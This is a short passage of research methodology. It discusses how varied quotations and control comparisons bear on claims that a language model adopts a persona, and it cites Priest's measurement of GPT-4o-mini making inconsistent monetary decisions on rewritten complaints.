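Using several quotations with different flaws also helps. One prompt could admire Smith, another could criticise him, and a third could ask the model to file his words. If the contrasts with the three versions were 10, 12 and 14 points, a flaw in any one version would be unlikely to explain them. If they were 2, 12 and 20 points, the result would depend too much on the method of quotation to support a claim about the persona.

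The objection applies more strongly to the comparison with no text, which changes the meaning, vocabulary, length and implied request at once. Someone who rejects the quotation because it is imperfectly matched can't use the raw shift from that comparison as evidence of adoption.

Priest had a similar problem, because rewriting a complaint in another style can change its facts, and measured the effect. In a sample of 40 complaints, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 5.0% of the time. After Priest excluded rewrites with flagged or mismatched facts, the rate was 4.7%. The judges agreed poorly, so some altered facts probably remained, but the ones they caught explained little of the inconsistency.
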